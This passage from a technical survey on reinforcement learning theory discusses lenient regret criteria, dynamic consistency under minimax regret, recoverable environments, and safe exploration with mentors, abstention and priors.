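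This rules out both explanations. The checkpoint started from the same histories as the failing agent, so the robot could still recover from its position, and it used the same network, so capacity was not the problem. Average reward alone could not have shown whether the problem was in the learner or in the state of its environment.

The result also means that the experiment contained no trap. It tested deviation regret only where recovery was possible, so it doesn't show how useful the measure is after an irreversible mistake. It also didn't test the importance-sampling estimator. Elelimy and colleagues do not say how they sampled the checkpoints' returns, but they could have copied the simulator and run it forward with a different policy, which an agent in the real world cannot do. With γ = 0.99 and a horizon of hundreds of steps, importance weights would probably have been far too noisy.

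Each checkpoint was a frozen policy, so the agents would have done better if they had stopped learning at the right moment. This is evidence against PPO with these settings in one environment. The case for continual learning requires that a better learner would have beaten the frozen policy, which this result does not show.

Later work has paid more attention to test environments than to deviation regret itself. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), including Elelimy and White, present a lightweight testbed in which the agent sees only part of a large world. They note that most continual learning experiments have added a hidden change to an environment and studied whether the agent loses its ability to learn. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ask for tests with one uninterrupted lifetime and no resets that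 could rescue the agent or undo its actions. They also warn against tuning an algorithm's settings on complete lifetimes, since an agent with only one life could not have had that information. The next volume of the journal that published the proposal (RLJ, 2026) lists a paper on preventing PPO from stagnating but no title about deviation regret.

### Which worlds the deviation should face

Deviation regret evaluates a deviation on the histories that the agent's own behaviour produced. It does not account for the different histories that the agent would have reached by following the deviation from the start. Critics of external regret object that such a comparison has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to the agent.

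Elelimy and colleagues answer that deviation regret has a clear interpretation: it measures how much the agent would have preferred the altered policy in the situations it actually faced. They point out that some methods for learning about one policy while following another also evaluate the new policy over short excursions from states that the old policy visited. They add that deviation regret does not require the histories a deviation would have created from the start, which nobody can observe.

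Their defence also cites cases in which low external regret implies low policy regret, but deviation regret is stricter than external regret when H is greater than 1, because it counts the environment's reactions within the horizon. An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat has no external regret, but over two undiscounted steps, switching to cooperation would earn it 0.6 instead of 0.4, so its deviation regret is positive from H = 2 onwards. With γ = 0.99 and an infinite horizon, switching would earn it 59.4 instead of 20. Against an opponent who retaliates forever after the first defection, cooperation earns nothing from then on, so the agent has no regret for continuing to defect.

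Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, make the opposite choice and use policy regret. They study language-model systems that select a combination of prompt and model parameters before each task. In their example, a coding agent works in a persistent workspace, so it starts each task with code written under earlier combinations. Policy regret evaluates each combination on the history it would have produced if the agent had used it throughout.

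Policy regret, the stricter comparison, needs stronger assumptions. The environment's memory must be limited to m rounds, and after each round the agent must learn what every candidate would have lost on its own separate history. In practice, this feedback would require a separate workspace for each candidate or a good approximation. With 16 candidates, m = 5 and 10,000 rounds, the bound on policy regret is about 750, or 0.075 per round. Deviation regret requires only one history, but the agent must act randomly enough for the importance weights to work.

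*MemPrice* (2026) proposes a lenient comparator for agents with limited memory, which have to discard details before they know which ones will matter. Discarding is irreversible, and the paper proves that every allocation method has linear worst-case regret against a hindsight policy that kept the right details. The proposed comparator also has full hindsight, but it acts in the memory states the agent actually reached, and its choices do not affect later states. This makes it more lenient than deviation regret, in which the consequences of a deviation unfold for H steps.

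### Agents that cannot be ranked

Elelimy and colleagues concede that lower deviation regret does not necessarily mean one agent is better than another, because the two have usually faced different situations. In their example, an agent must first choose LEFT or RIGHT with no information about either. LEFT leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock. RIGHT leads to endless games of Go against a strong but beatable opponent.

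An agent that happens to go LEFT will soon win nearly every game, while one that goes RIGHT may win less often even if it is a far more capable learner. Expected reward would favour the first agent because of one uninformed choice. Elelimy and colleagues consider this no more sensible than comparing regrets across the two worlds.

An agent with lower regret can also perform much worse. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. The agent on the left plays paper 95% of the time and averages 0.95 per game. It could gain 0.05 by always playing paper, so its regret is 0.05 per game. The agent on the right never wins, but its regret is 0 because no policy in its deviation set would win either.

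Elelimy and colleagues think a partial ordering may be possible but do not define one. They suggest using deviation regret to judge whether an agent is adapting well and accept that leaderboards may still need expected reward.

The argument for disregarding the first choice also assumes that the agent knows nothing, but deviation regret treats informed and uninformed agents alike. If a sign at the fork had said that LEFT was easy and RIGHT was nearly hopeless, an agent that ignored it would have one or a few bad terms in an average over T worlds. Their effect would vanish as T grew, so the agent could end up with the same score as one that had no sign to read.

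### Places where nothing can be learned

An agent can also achieve low deviation regret by entering a region where no deviation would improve its rewards. Elelimy and colleagues reply that the horizon H can grow over time, though more slowly than T. If some deviation leads to a better region, a long enough horizon will include the rewards there, and the agent will have positive regret until it leaves its current region.

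A longer horizon works in the undiscounted version of STAY and SWITCH, where going back becomes worthwhile at H = 13. It fails with γ = 1/2, because going back is worth −8 even over an infinite horizon, while staying is worth 2. A longer horizon helps only if the discount factor gives distant rewards enough weight. The agent's deviation set must also include a policy that finds the way out, and a limited agent may be unable to represent such a policy.

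A growing horizon also makes estimation harder. If H grows as √T, it is 100 after 10,000 steps, and importance weights can reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, even for an agent that chooses between two actions at random. The consistency proof for an infinite horizon avoids such large weights by looking ahead only about log T steps. An agent could therefore have positive deviation regret for staying in a poor region but no practical way to detect it from its own experience.

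If an agent cannot escape its situation, the choice of horizon or discount factor makes no difference. Elelimy and colleagues accept this consequence, since in their view an agent is doing the best it can in its situation when no deviation would have gained anything.

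## Whether low regret at every decision adds up to a good plan

Value gaps and deviation regret do not count the options an agent has already lost. For good performance by these standards at every decision to add up to a good plan, the agent needs what economists and philosophers call dynamic consistency, meaning that a plan that is best at the start remains best at every later point the agent reaches by following it. Agents that maximise expected utility have this property, but agents that minimise worst-case regret often lack it.

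### Why expected utility can ignore lost options

*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) describes a walker who can buy a newspaper with a weather forecast before deciding whether to take a waterproof. The newspaper costs one unit of utility.

| Choices | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| No newspaper, waterproof | 10 | 15 |
| No newspaper, no waterproof | 5 | 20 |
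| Newspaper, waterproof | 9 | 14 |
| Newspaper, no waterproof | 4 | 19 |

Suppose that rain has probability 1/2 and that the newspaper's forecast is right 80% of the time. Backward induction solves the last choice first. After a forecast of rain, taking the waterproof is worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 14 = 10, and leaving it is worth 7. After a dry forecast, taking it is worth 13, and leaving it is worth 16. A walker who buys the newspaper and follows the forecast can therefore expect (10 + 16)/2 = 13, compared with 12.5 for either choice without a newspaper.

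Buying the newspaper removes the two options in the top rows, but the plan remains best. To see why this holds in general, let E be something the agent might learn, such as a forecast of rain. Then

EU(plan) = P(E) · EU(plan | E) + P(not E) · EU(plan | not E)

If another action were better by d after the agent observes E, changing only that part of the plan would raise the plan's total value by P(E) · d, so the plan could not have been best at the start. This argument assumes that the agent's utilities stay fixed and that it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. It also requires P(E) > 0, because a plan can be best overall and still prescribe a foolish action after a forecast that has zero probability.

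The same equation shows how mistakes add up. A walker who buys the newspaper but always takes the waterproof loses 3 after a dry forecast and nothing after a forecast of rain. The plan is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 less than the best one. An agent of this kind that loses little at every decision, including the first, therefore has a good plan.

Including the lost options in the comparison would not change which option has the lowest expected regret. After a forecast of rain, the expected regret relative to the best remaining choice in hindsight is 1 with the waterproof and 4 without it. If the comparison also includes the lost options, those without a newspaper, both figures rise by 1. Expected regret is the expected utility of the best choice in hindsight minus the expected utility of the option itself, and the first term is the same for every option.

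### Minimax regret and the procrastinating student

An agent with no probabilities for the possible environments needs another rule. Minimax regret picks the option whose worst-case regret is smallest, as the coin toss does in Heaven or Hell. If u(f, s) is the utility of option f in state s, its regret relative to a menu M is

regret(f, s) = max over g in M of u(g, s) − u(f, s)

Removing an option from the menu M can lower regret in one state but not in another, so it can change which remaining option the rule picks. Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether the menu should keep forgone opportunities, which are plans the agent could have followed at the start but has since ruled out by its own actions.

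In their main example, a student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. The following numbers satisfy their conditions. Playing is worth 5 on the first day and 4 on the second. Studying on both days is worth 11 if the exam is hard and nothing if it is easy. Never studying loses 6 if the exam is hard.

| Plan | Utility if hard | Utility if easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Worst case |
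|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 11 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The student plays on the first day, intending to study on the second. The next day, the result depends on the menu.

| Choice on the second day | Worst case, remaining options only | Worst case, all three plans |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 4 | 6 |
| Play | 2 | 8 |

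If she considers only the remaining options, she plays again, although she has learned nothing new about the exam. Removing the lost plan lowers the standard for a hard exam from 11 to 5, so failing a hard exam would cause little regret, less than missing the pleasure of playing. If she still includes the lost plan in the comparison, she studies as intended.

Foresight doesn't help the student. If she predicts that she won't study on the second day, she has only two plans that she will carry out. Playing on both days has a worst-case regret of 8 and studying on both has 9, so she plays on both.

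Halpern and Leung prove that such reversals cannot happen if the menu stays fixed and the agent learns nothing new. Each plan then keeps the same regret throughout, so the plan with the lowest regret still has the lowest after others drop out.

An agent that ignores forgone opportunities cannot always follow the plan that minimizes its maximum regret. In two example problems, moving left leads to a choice between (1, 2) and (2.1, 1), where each pair lists the payoffs in two possible states. Moving right gives (3, 0) in the first problem and (0, 3) in the second. The plan that minimizes maximum regret is to move left in both, then take (2.1, 1) in the first and (1, 2) in the second. After moving left, an agent that ignores the option it gave up faces the same choice in both problems, so it must abandon that plan in one of them.

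Keeping lost options in the comparison can also help when the agent does learn something. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, considers an investor who can sell a stock now for a net gain of 0 or hold it for one or two periods. The plan with the lowest worst-case regret, 11, is to hold at first and sell if the price falls. Once the price has fallen, selling gives −7 and holding gives either 4 or −16. Holding now has the lower worst-case regret, 9 against 11, so the investor breaks the plan, which raises the worst-case regret of the whole strategy to 16. If the comparison had still included the lost chance to sell for 0, holding would have had a worst-case regret of 16 and selling 11, and the investor would have sold.

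### When the agent learns something on the way

New information can cause a reversal even if the agent has lost no options. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible environments, A and B. The agent has only one action at the first step. In A, this action leads to state s_A with probability 99% and to s_B with probability 1%. In B, the probabilities are reversed. The agent then has to bet $100 on which environment it is in. The table lists the expected winnings and regret of each plan.

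| Bet in s_A | Bet in s_B | Utility in A | Utility in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| A | B | 98 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| B | A | −98 | −98 | 198 | 198 |
| B | B | −100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

The best plan bets on the environment that the state suggests and has a worst-case regret of 2.

Beukman and colleagues then consider local regret, which is the value gap, and ask the agent to minimise its worst case over the environments that remain possible. In s_A, the agent faces these figures:

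| Bet in s_A | Utility in A | Utility in B | Regret in A | Regret in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| B | −100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |

Either bet could cause a regret of 200, so the agent minimises its worst case by tossing a coin, which reduces it to 100. The same happens in s_B. An agent that minimises local regret in both states wins half its bets whichever environment it is in, so its regret over the whole problem is 100.

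Beukman and colleagues explain that the best plan hedges across the two states by committing fully in each, and loses only when the unlikely state comes up. Once the agent is in s_A, the local criterion no longer counts what would have happened in s_B, so the agent has to hedge within s_A. The criterion also ignores the evidence that s_A is 99 times as likely in A as in B. An agent that maximised expected utility would use this evidence and follow the best plan for any initial probability of A between 1% and 99%.

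One could move the comparator back to the start and require the agent, at every point, to minimise its regret over the whole run across the environments still possible at that point. Beukman and colleagues show that a policy that does this may not exist. In Heaven or Hell, the first reward reveals the environment, so the policy would have to begin with the right action for both environments, which is impossible.

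#### A condition for dynamic consistency

Halpern and Leung state a condition under which new information causes no reversals. They represent uncertainty by a set of probability distributions, which may carry different weights, and their agent minimises its worst-case expected regret over the set. The menu must include forgone opportunities, and the set of beliefs must be rectangular. Without weights, this means roughly that if P₁, P₂ and P₃ are in the set, then the set must also allow

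P₃(E) · P₁(· | E) + P₃(not E) · P₂(· | not E)

for any event E the agent might learn. The agent must be willing to combine any of its views about whether E will happen with any of its views about what would follow in either case. One can then calculate a plan's regret at the start from its regrets after E and after not-E, much as in the equation for expected utility. Halpern and Leung prove that, for closed and convex sets of beliefs, a suitably weighted version of this condition is equivalent to their axiom of dynamic consistency. They warn that rectangularity often fails in practice.

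The betting example does not meet the condition, and enforcing it there would lead to a worse plan. To meet it, the agent would have to allow for a world in which s_A comes up 99% of the time and always indicates B, while s_B always indicates A. The best plan would have an expected regret of 200 in that world, so the agent would decide from the start to toss coins. It would then be dynamically consistent, but its worst-case regret in the original problem would be 100, so dynamic consistency does not guarantee a good plan.

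Likelihood updating, another method that Halpern and Leung discuss, works better in this case. It reduces the weight of a belief that predicted the observations badly. In s_A, the weight of environment B falls to 1/99 of A's. The weighted regret is then about 2 for betting on A and 200 for betting on B, so an agent that picks one of the two bets follows the best plan. An agent that can randomise bets against the evidence 1% of the time, which raises its worst-case regret over the whole problem to about 4.

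#### Good plans that neglect easy cases

A plan that minimises worst-case regret from the start can also contain poor decisions. In another of Beukman and colleagues' examples, an agent has to pull the right one of 64 levers. It gains 10 for the right lever and loses 10 for a wrong one, or 1 instead of 10 if it is told which lever is right. Guessing without the answer has an expected regret of about 19.7, the lowest worst case any plan can achieve. Pulling a wrong lever with the answer has a regret of only 2, so a plan can minimise worst-case regret and still pull a wrong lever every time the agent knows the right one. In experiments, agents trained mostly on high-regret cases did fail when they could see the answer.

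Beukman and colleagues' remedy keeps the minimax plan in the hardest environments and improves the agent's behaviour only in situations that never arise there. Their agent solved every case where the answer was visible and still guessed at random in the others. Improving each decision separately could have broken the overall guarantee, as it does in the betting example.

### Whether bygones should count

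The economist Peter Hammond defended a view called consequentialism, on which a choice should depend only on the consequences that are still possible. Mark Machina described it as "snipping" off the rest of the decision tree and treating what remains as a new problem. The student's two choices on the second day have the same consequences whether or not she could have studied the day before, so on this view the lost plan gives her no reason to study.

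Hammond also required an agent's later choices to match its plans. An agent that picks a from {a, b, c} but b from {a, b} fails this test. If it first has to choose between c and keeping {a, b} open, it keeps {a, b} open, planning to take a, but then takes b. Hayashi proves more generally that, under uncertainty, agents that disregard past options can be fully dynamically consistent only if their choices do not depend on the menu. A consequentialist can conclude that minimax regret is at fault and that lost options are still irrelevant.

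The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected a different part of the argument. As Huntley and Troffaes explain, he distinguished dynamic consistency from separability, which requires an agent to treat the rest of a problem as if it were the whole. A resolute agent gives up separability and carries out the plan it adopted at the start. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), McClennen and David Gauthier held that a rational agent deliberates in the way that best serves its concerns, even if this sometimes requires an action that does not serve them best.

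Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and drinking it would gain you nothing because you would already have the money. But you cannot form the intention if you expect to change your mind. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to drink, which many philosophers find implausible.

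Concern about lost options can also distort behaviour. *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Krähmer and Stone, 2005) finds that regret can make agents too conservative or lead them to try to make up for missed opportunities.

The student keeps to her plan only if the memory of an option she can no longer take influences her choice, and a consequentialist rejects that influence. To follow the best plan, the bettor needs to remember only how likely each environment was to lead to s_A, which is evidence relevant to the bet still to come. A consequentialist can therefore accept the best plan in the betting example without accepting that lost options matter.

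## When a lenient guarantee implies low ordinary regret

Lenient criteria do not count the reward an agent loses by reaching worse states than its comparator. When that loss is small, a lenient guarantee also implies low ordinary regret. The loss may be small because the agent can recover from its mistakes in that environment. Otherwise the agent has to avoid serious mistakes by getting help from a mentor, doing nothing when it is unsure, or using prior beliefs about which actions are safe to try.

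### Environments that allow recovery

An agent whose value gap vanishes makes good use of whatever situation it is in. It should also do well overall if every situation it could have reached becomes about equally promising. Leike and colleagues make this precise with a condition they call recoverability:

sup over π of |E\*[V\*(h_t)] − E^π[V\*(h_t)]| → 0 as t → ∞

Here V\*(h_t) is the best achievable value from the history at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1. E\* is its expectation if the agent has followed the optimal policy so far, and E^π is its expectation if the agent has followed π. The condition therefore requires that even an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for t − 1 steps loses almost nothing from then on if it switches to the optimal policy. This permits irreversible moves between equally good regions but excludes Heaven or Hell, where the difference between the two expectations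 is 1 at every step after the first.

Recoverability also depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Suppose an agent can undo any mistake in ten steps, during which it earns nothing, and otherwise earns 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, those ten steps account for 9.6% of the remaining discount weight, however late the mistake occurs, so the environment is not recoverable. If step t has weight e^(−√t)/√t, the effective horizon grows over time, and the ten steps account for 4.9% of the remaining weight after a mistake at step 10,000 and 0.5% after one at step 1,000,000. Leike and colleagues note that with a growing horizon, every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states is recoverable, even if the agent only partly observes the state.

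Their theorem states that an agent has sublinear ordinary regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean and its discounting meets three conditions. The discount weights must be positive, they must decrease over time, and the effective horizon must grow more slowly than t. Otherwise the agent could neglect steps with little or no weight, or keep spending a fixed share of its time exploring.

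The proof compares the agent with a rival policy, such as the one that earns the most in T steps. It connects them through four expected values at a late step t. The last column gives these values for Heaven or Hell when the rival goes to heaven and the agent tosses a coin.

| Expected value at step t | Relation to the row above | Heaven or Hell |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's own value | | 1 |
| Best value from the rival's history | At least as high, by definition | 1 |
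| Best value from the agent's history | Nearly equal, by recoverability | 1/2 |
| Agent's own value | Nearly equal, by asymptotic optimality | 1/2 |

In Heaven or Hell, only the recoverability step fails. The agent still achieves the best value available from its own history, but that value is on average half the rival's.

If every step holds, then from some step t₀ onwards the rival's discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by less than any chosen ε. A lemma converts this into a bound on undiscounted regret over T steps:

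t₀ + ε(T − t₀ + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H

where H is the number of steps after T that carry all but a share ε of the remaining weight. The agent may lose everything before t₀ and about ε per step afterwards. The last term is needed because the discounted comparison also counts rewards after T. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, ε = 0.01, t₀ = 10,000 and T = 1,000,000, H is about 9,200 and the bound is about 29,000, or 0.03 per step. (The paper's approximation for H omits a factor of 2.) In practice nobody knows t₀, so the theorem gives no rate.

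Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any horizon, and Leike concludes that it achieves sublinear regret in recoverable environments. Inq is also optimal in mean, but its guarantee requires a bounded horizon, which makes recoverability a very strong assumption.

Without recoverability, even an agent that knows the environment can have linear regret, because discounting makes it short-sighted. Suppose an agent with γ = 1/2 must choose between two irreversible options. The first gives a reward of 1 now and 0.4 per step afterwards, and the second gives nothing now and 1 per step afterwards. The agent values them at 0.7 and 0.5, so it takes the first and gets 0.6 less reward on every later step than the second would have given.

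The converse of the theorem is false. The bandit agent described earlier, which pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, has only logarithmic regret but is not optimal in mean.

### Separating bad actions from bad states

In environments with traps, the agent needs some other protection. Plaut and colleagues give it a mentor and define regret by running the two separately for T steps from the same starting state. The mentor may be suboptimal, so this equals ordinary regret only if the mentor follows the best policy. Writing s_t and a_t for the agent's states and actions, s′_t for the mentor's states and m(s) for the mentor's action in state s, the regret is

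E[Σ r(s′_t, m(s′_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

Plaut and colleagues add and subtract the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. This splits the regret into two parts:

- State-based regret: E[Σ r(s′_t, m(s′_t)) − Σ r(s_t, m(s_t))]
- Action-based regret: E[Σ r(s_t, m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)]

Action-based regret is a lenient criterion because it measures only how much worse the agent's choices are than the mentor's would have been in the same states. State-based regret is the loss from having reached different states than the mentor would have.

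Suppose that in Heaven or Hell the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell. At the first step they are in the same state, where the mentor's action pays 1 and the agent's pays 0, so the action-based regret is 1. At every later step both actions pay 0 in the agent's state, while the mentor earns 1 in heaven. The state-based regret is therefore T − 1. (In Plaut and colleagues' version the rewards start one step later, so the total is T − 1 and all of it is state-based.)

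The guarantees of Mentee and the pessimistic agent compare values from the agent's own history, so they do not limit state-based regret. Plaut and colleagues limit both parts of regret, using an algorithm they build from a simpler problem through three reductions.

#### Predicting the mentor

In the simpler problem, the agent predicts which of two actions the mentor would take in each state, and learns the answer every time. The agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. The Littlestone dimension of this class measures its richness as the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner. If the dimension is d, some algorithm makes at most d mistakes however long it runs.

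Many simple classes have infinite Littlestone dimension, including rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x". They may still have finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of states on which the policies can produce every combination of actions. For the braking rules, it is 1. If the states are somewhat random, so that no region is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed distribution, a finite VC dimension d is enough to keep the number of mistakes to order d log T + 1/σ.

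An agent that asked at every step would never become self-sufficient, so in the first reduction the agent asks with probability k/T at each step and updates its predictions only on the answers. If the original algorithm makes R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new one makes at most (T/k) · R(k) mistakes on average in T steps, because the steps on which it asks are a random sample. With Littlestone dimension 5, a million steps and about 32,000 questions, this bound is about 160 mistakes.

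#### Making each mistake cheap

One fatal mistake among those 160 would ruin the run, so the second reduction adds a test of familiarity. The agent finds the nearest earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took the action the agent now plans to take. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks for help again and copies the mentor.

This works under an assumption called local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in state s. For some constant L and all states s and s′,

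|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

In other words, what the mentor did in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry a similar risk of cancer. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure how far its current state is from earlier ones.

Each remaining mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). With n = 1 and a million steps, ε is 0.001, so 160 mistakes add at most 0.16L. The familiarity test requires extra questions, but their number is also sublinear in T because the agent needs only enough to cover the region it visits. The total added risk goes to zero as T grows, which is a far stronger guarantee than one where only the average goes to zero.

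The mentor's possible policies must be limited in some way. In their earlier work on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, with no pattern from section to section, and the other is slightly risky, most of all in the middle.

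Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million random inputs. It can know the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and must guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 0.000025 each time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

#### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The catastrophe criterion is itself lenient, because it compares the agent's actions with the mentor's in the states the agent visits. The third reduction shows that it nevertheless implies low regret against a mentor who acts separately from the start. If the lenient regret is at most R for every function μ that satisfies local generalization, then, when local generalization also holds for transitions and rewards,

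regret against the separate mentor ≤ (T + 1) · R

The algorithm never observes μ or the rewards, so it behaves the same whatever they are and meets the demand for every μ at once. One can therefore choose a μ that measures how likely the agent is to move to the states that the mentor's action would lead to.

To see why this limits state-based regret, suppose the agent and the mentor start in the same state and share the same random draws. While they are in the same state, they can separate only if the agent takes a different action. Local generalization of the transition probabilities limits the chance of separating to Lε for each such mistake. In the example with 160 mistakes, the chance that they ever separate is at most 0.16L. Separation adds at most 1 to regret per remaining step, so state-based regret is at most 0.16L · T. Each mistake can also directly add up to 1 to action-based regret,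 for a total of at most 160.

The lenient guarantee has to be strong because the bound multiplies lenient regret by T + 1. A lenient regret of √T would count as success under most criteria, but here it gives a bound above T^1.5, which exceeds the maximum possible loss. In Heaven or Hell, an agent that guesses wrong has a lenient regret of 1, and the factor T + 1 makes the bound large enough to cover its full loss. Plaut and colleagues' agent never makes that guess, because at the first step it has no earlier state to compare with and has to ask.

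The final regret is of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

with σ dropping out in the Littlestone case. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks therefore both fall as T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors:

| Dimension n | T^(−1/(2n+2)) after a million steps | Steps needed to reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10⁴ |
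| 2 | 0.10 | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |

The rate is so slow in higher dimensions because the agent has to ask questions throughout the whole space. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the rate considerably. They also concede that the algorithm effectively needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, and that it is not ready for practical use.

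### Other kinds of help

Kosoy allows a suboptimal adviser too, but her agent can outperform it. At each step the agent either acts or delegates the choice to the adviser. The adviser must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some minimum p. In a bandit, where no action is fatal, an adviser that chooses at random qualifies. An agent that always delegated to it would have linear regret, whereas Kosoy's agent learns which arm is best.

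The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It repeatedly samples a hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, but takes an action itself only if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis the agent has not ruled out. Since the adviser avoids traps, such an action must be safe. In Heaven or Hell, neither action passes this test, so the agent delegates, the adviser leads it to heaven, and the agent learns from the observation which hypothesis is true.

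Kosoy's regret is ordinary regret with discounting, and the result concerns increasingly patient agents. If T is the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), total regret is of order T^(3/4) and the number of delegations is typically of order T^(1/4). But the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. Ignoring a constant, with two actions, p = 0.1 and modest losses from non-fatal errors, the bound guarantees an average regret below 0.1 at a horizon of about 11 million steps for two hypotheses and about 550 billion for ten.

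In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), Maillard, Mann and colleagues let the learner request roll-outs instead of advice. The learner can specify a policy and see what happens when that policy runs, without suffering the consequences. For a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm has regret of order √T and requests only about log T transitions. But Plaut and colleagues point out that both quantities also depend on a parameter for how bad an irreversible action can be, which makes them linear in T in the worst case.

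| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Infinitely many | Finitely many | Finitely many |
| Help | Mentor's action in the current state | Adviser takes an action | Roll-outs of the learner's policy |
| Quality of help | Any, but regret is relative to the mentor | Avoids traps and is sometimes optimal | Does not depend on an adviser's skill |
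| Regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(3/4) | √T, apart from the parameter for irreversible harm |
| Amount of help | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | T^(1/4) | log T, with the same qualification |

The faster rates apply to finite state spaces, where an agent that runs long enough can ask about every state. Plaut and colleagues object that the exact same state never recurs in the real world. Their rate is slow because their agent has to transfer knowledge between states that are similar but not identical.

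### Caution without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. *Learning When Not to Learn* studies an agent that can abstain instead. At each step it receives an input x, described by n numbers, and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs and is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input.

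The agent's choices do not affect later inputs, so state-based regret is zero, and lenient and ordinary regret are the same. The danger comes from the size of a single loss. The paper proves that an agent that always commits at the first step has infinite expected regret if the reward is 1 − L‖x‖ and the inputs' average distance from the origin is infinite.

Caution is not always enough either. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and the reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that ever commits may lose LT − 1 in one step, while an agent that never commits may miss a reward of 1 at all T steps. With L = 1 and T = 10,000, these losses are 9,999 and 10,000. As in Heaven or Hell, the agent can't tell the two cases apart until it commits, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

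The paper's algorithm succeeds when enough of the inputs are familiar. It abstains whenever an input lies more than about ln T from the origin. Inside that radius, it divides the space into small cubes and commits in each one until the rewards show, with high confidence, that committing there does harm, after which it abstains in that cube. For T = 1,000,000 steps the radius is about 13.8, so with L = 1 no single commitment has an expected loss much above 14, which the agent can tolerate while it learns.

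For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, expected regret is of order

(L + v) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where v measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on distant inputs. It is sublinear for any fixed distribution, because the probability goes to zero as T grows. If the probability of a distance above R is 1/R², for example, this term is about 5,200 after a million steps.

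The bound is weak for short runs. An agent that always abstains loses at most 1 per step, and even with n = 1, the other term falls below 1 per step only after about 25 million steps, ignoring constants. The paper also notes that no error in its model is absolutely irreparable. A loss of 10,000 ruins a run of 10,000 steps but hardly matters in a run of a billion, while a trap does damage for as long as the agent runs.

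Abstention therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem, in which the agent chooses between a safe action with reward 1/2 and an untried one that leads to permanent reward or permanent loss. The cautious bandit algorithm can start with familiar inputs, where harm is limited, and move on to less familiar ones. In the earlier problem, the agent learns nothing about the untried action by taking the safe one.

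### Prior beliefs that make exploration safe

Kosoy argues that an agent can avoid traps only with some prior knowledge about the environment, which people can write down or supply during learning. In Bayesian terms, this knowledge is a prior over possible environments. A prior is learnable if some algorithm's ordinary regret, averaged over the prior and taken as a share of total reward, goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

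Priors that include traps are generally not learnable. In Heaven or Hell, for instance, knowing which environment is more likely makes expected regret grow more slowly, but the growth is still linear.

The natural standard in such cases is Bayes-optimality, which means maximising expected reward under the agent's prior. In the choice between the safe action and the untried one, a patient Bayes-optimal agent takes the untried action only if q, the probability that it leads to permanent reward, exceeds 1/2. Low γ-regret in both environments would require taking it even at q = 0.01, when its expected reward is 0.01 per step and the safe action's is 0.5. Bayes-optimality makes the agent weigh a possible disaster against a possible gain, though it does not guarantee low ordinary regret.

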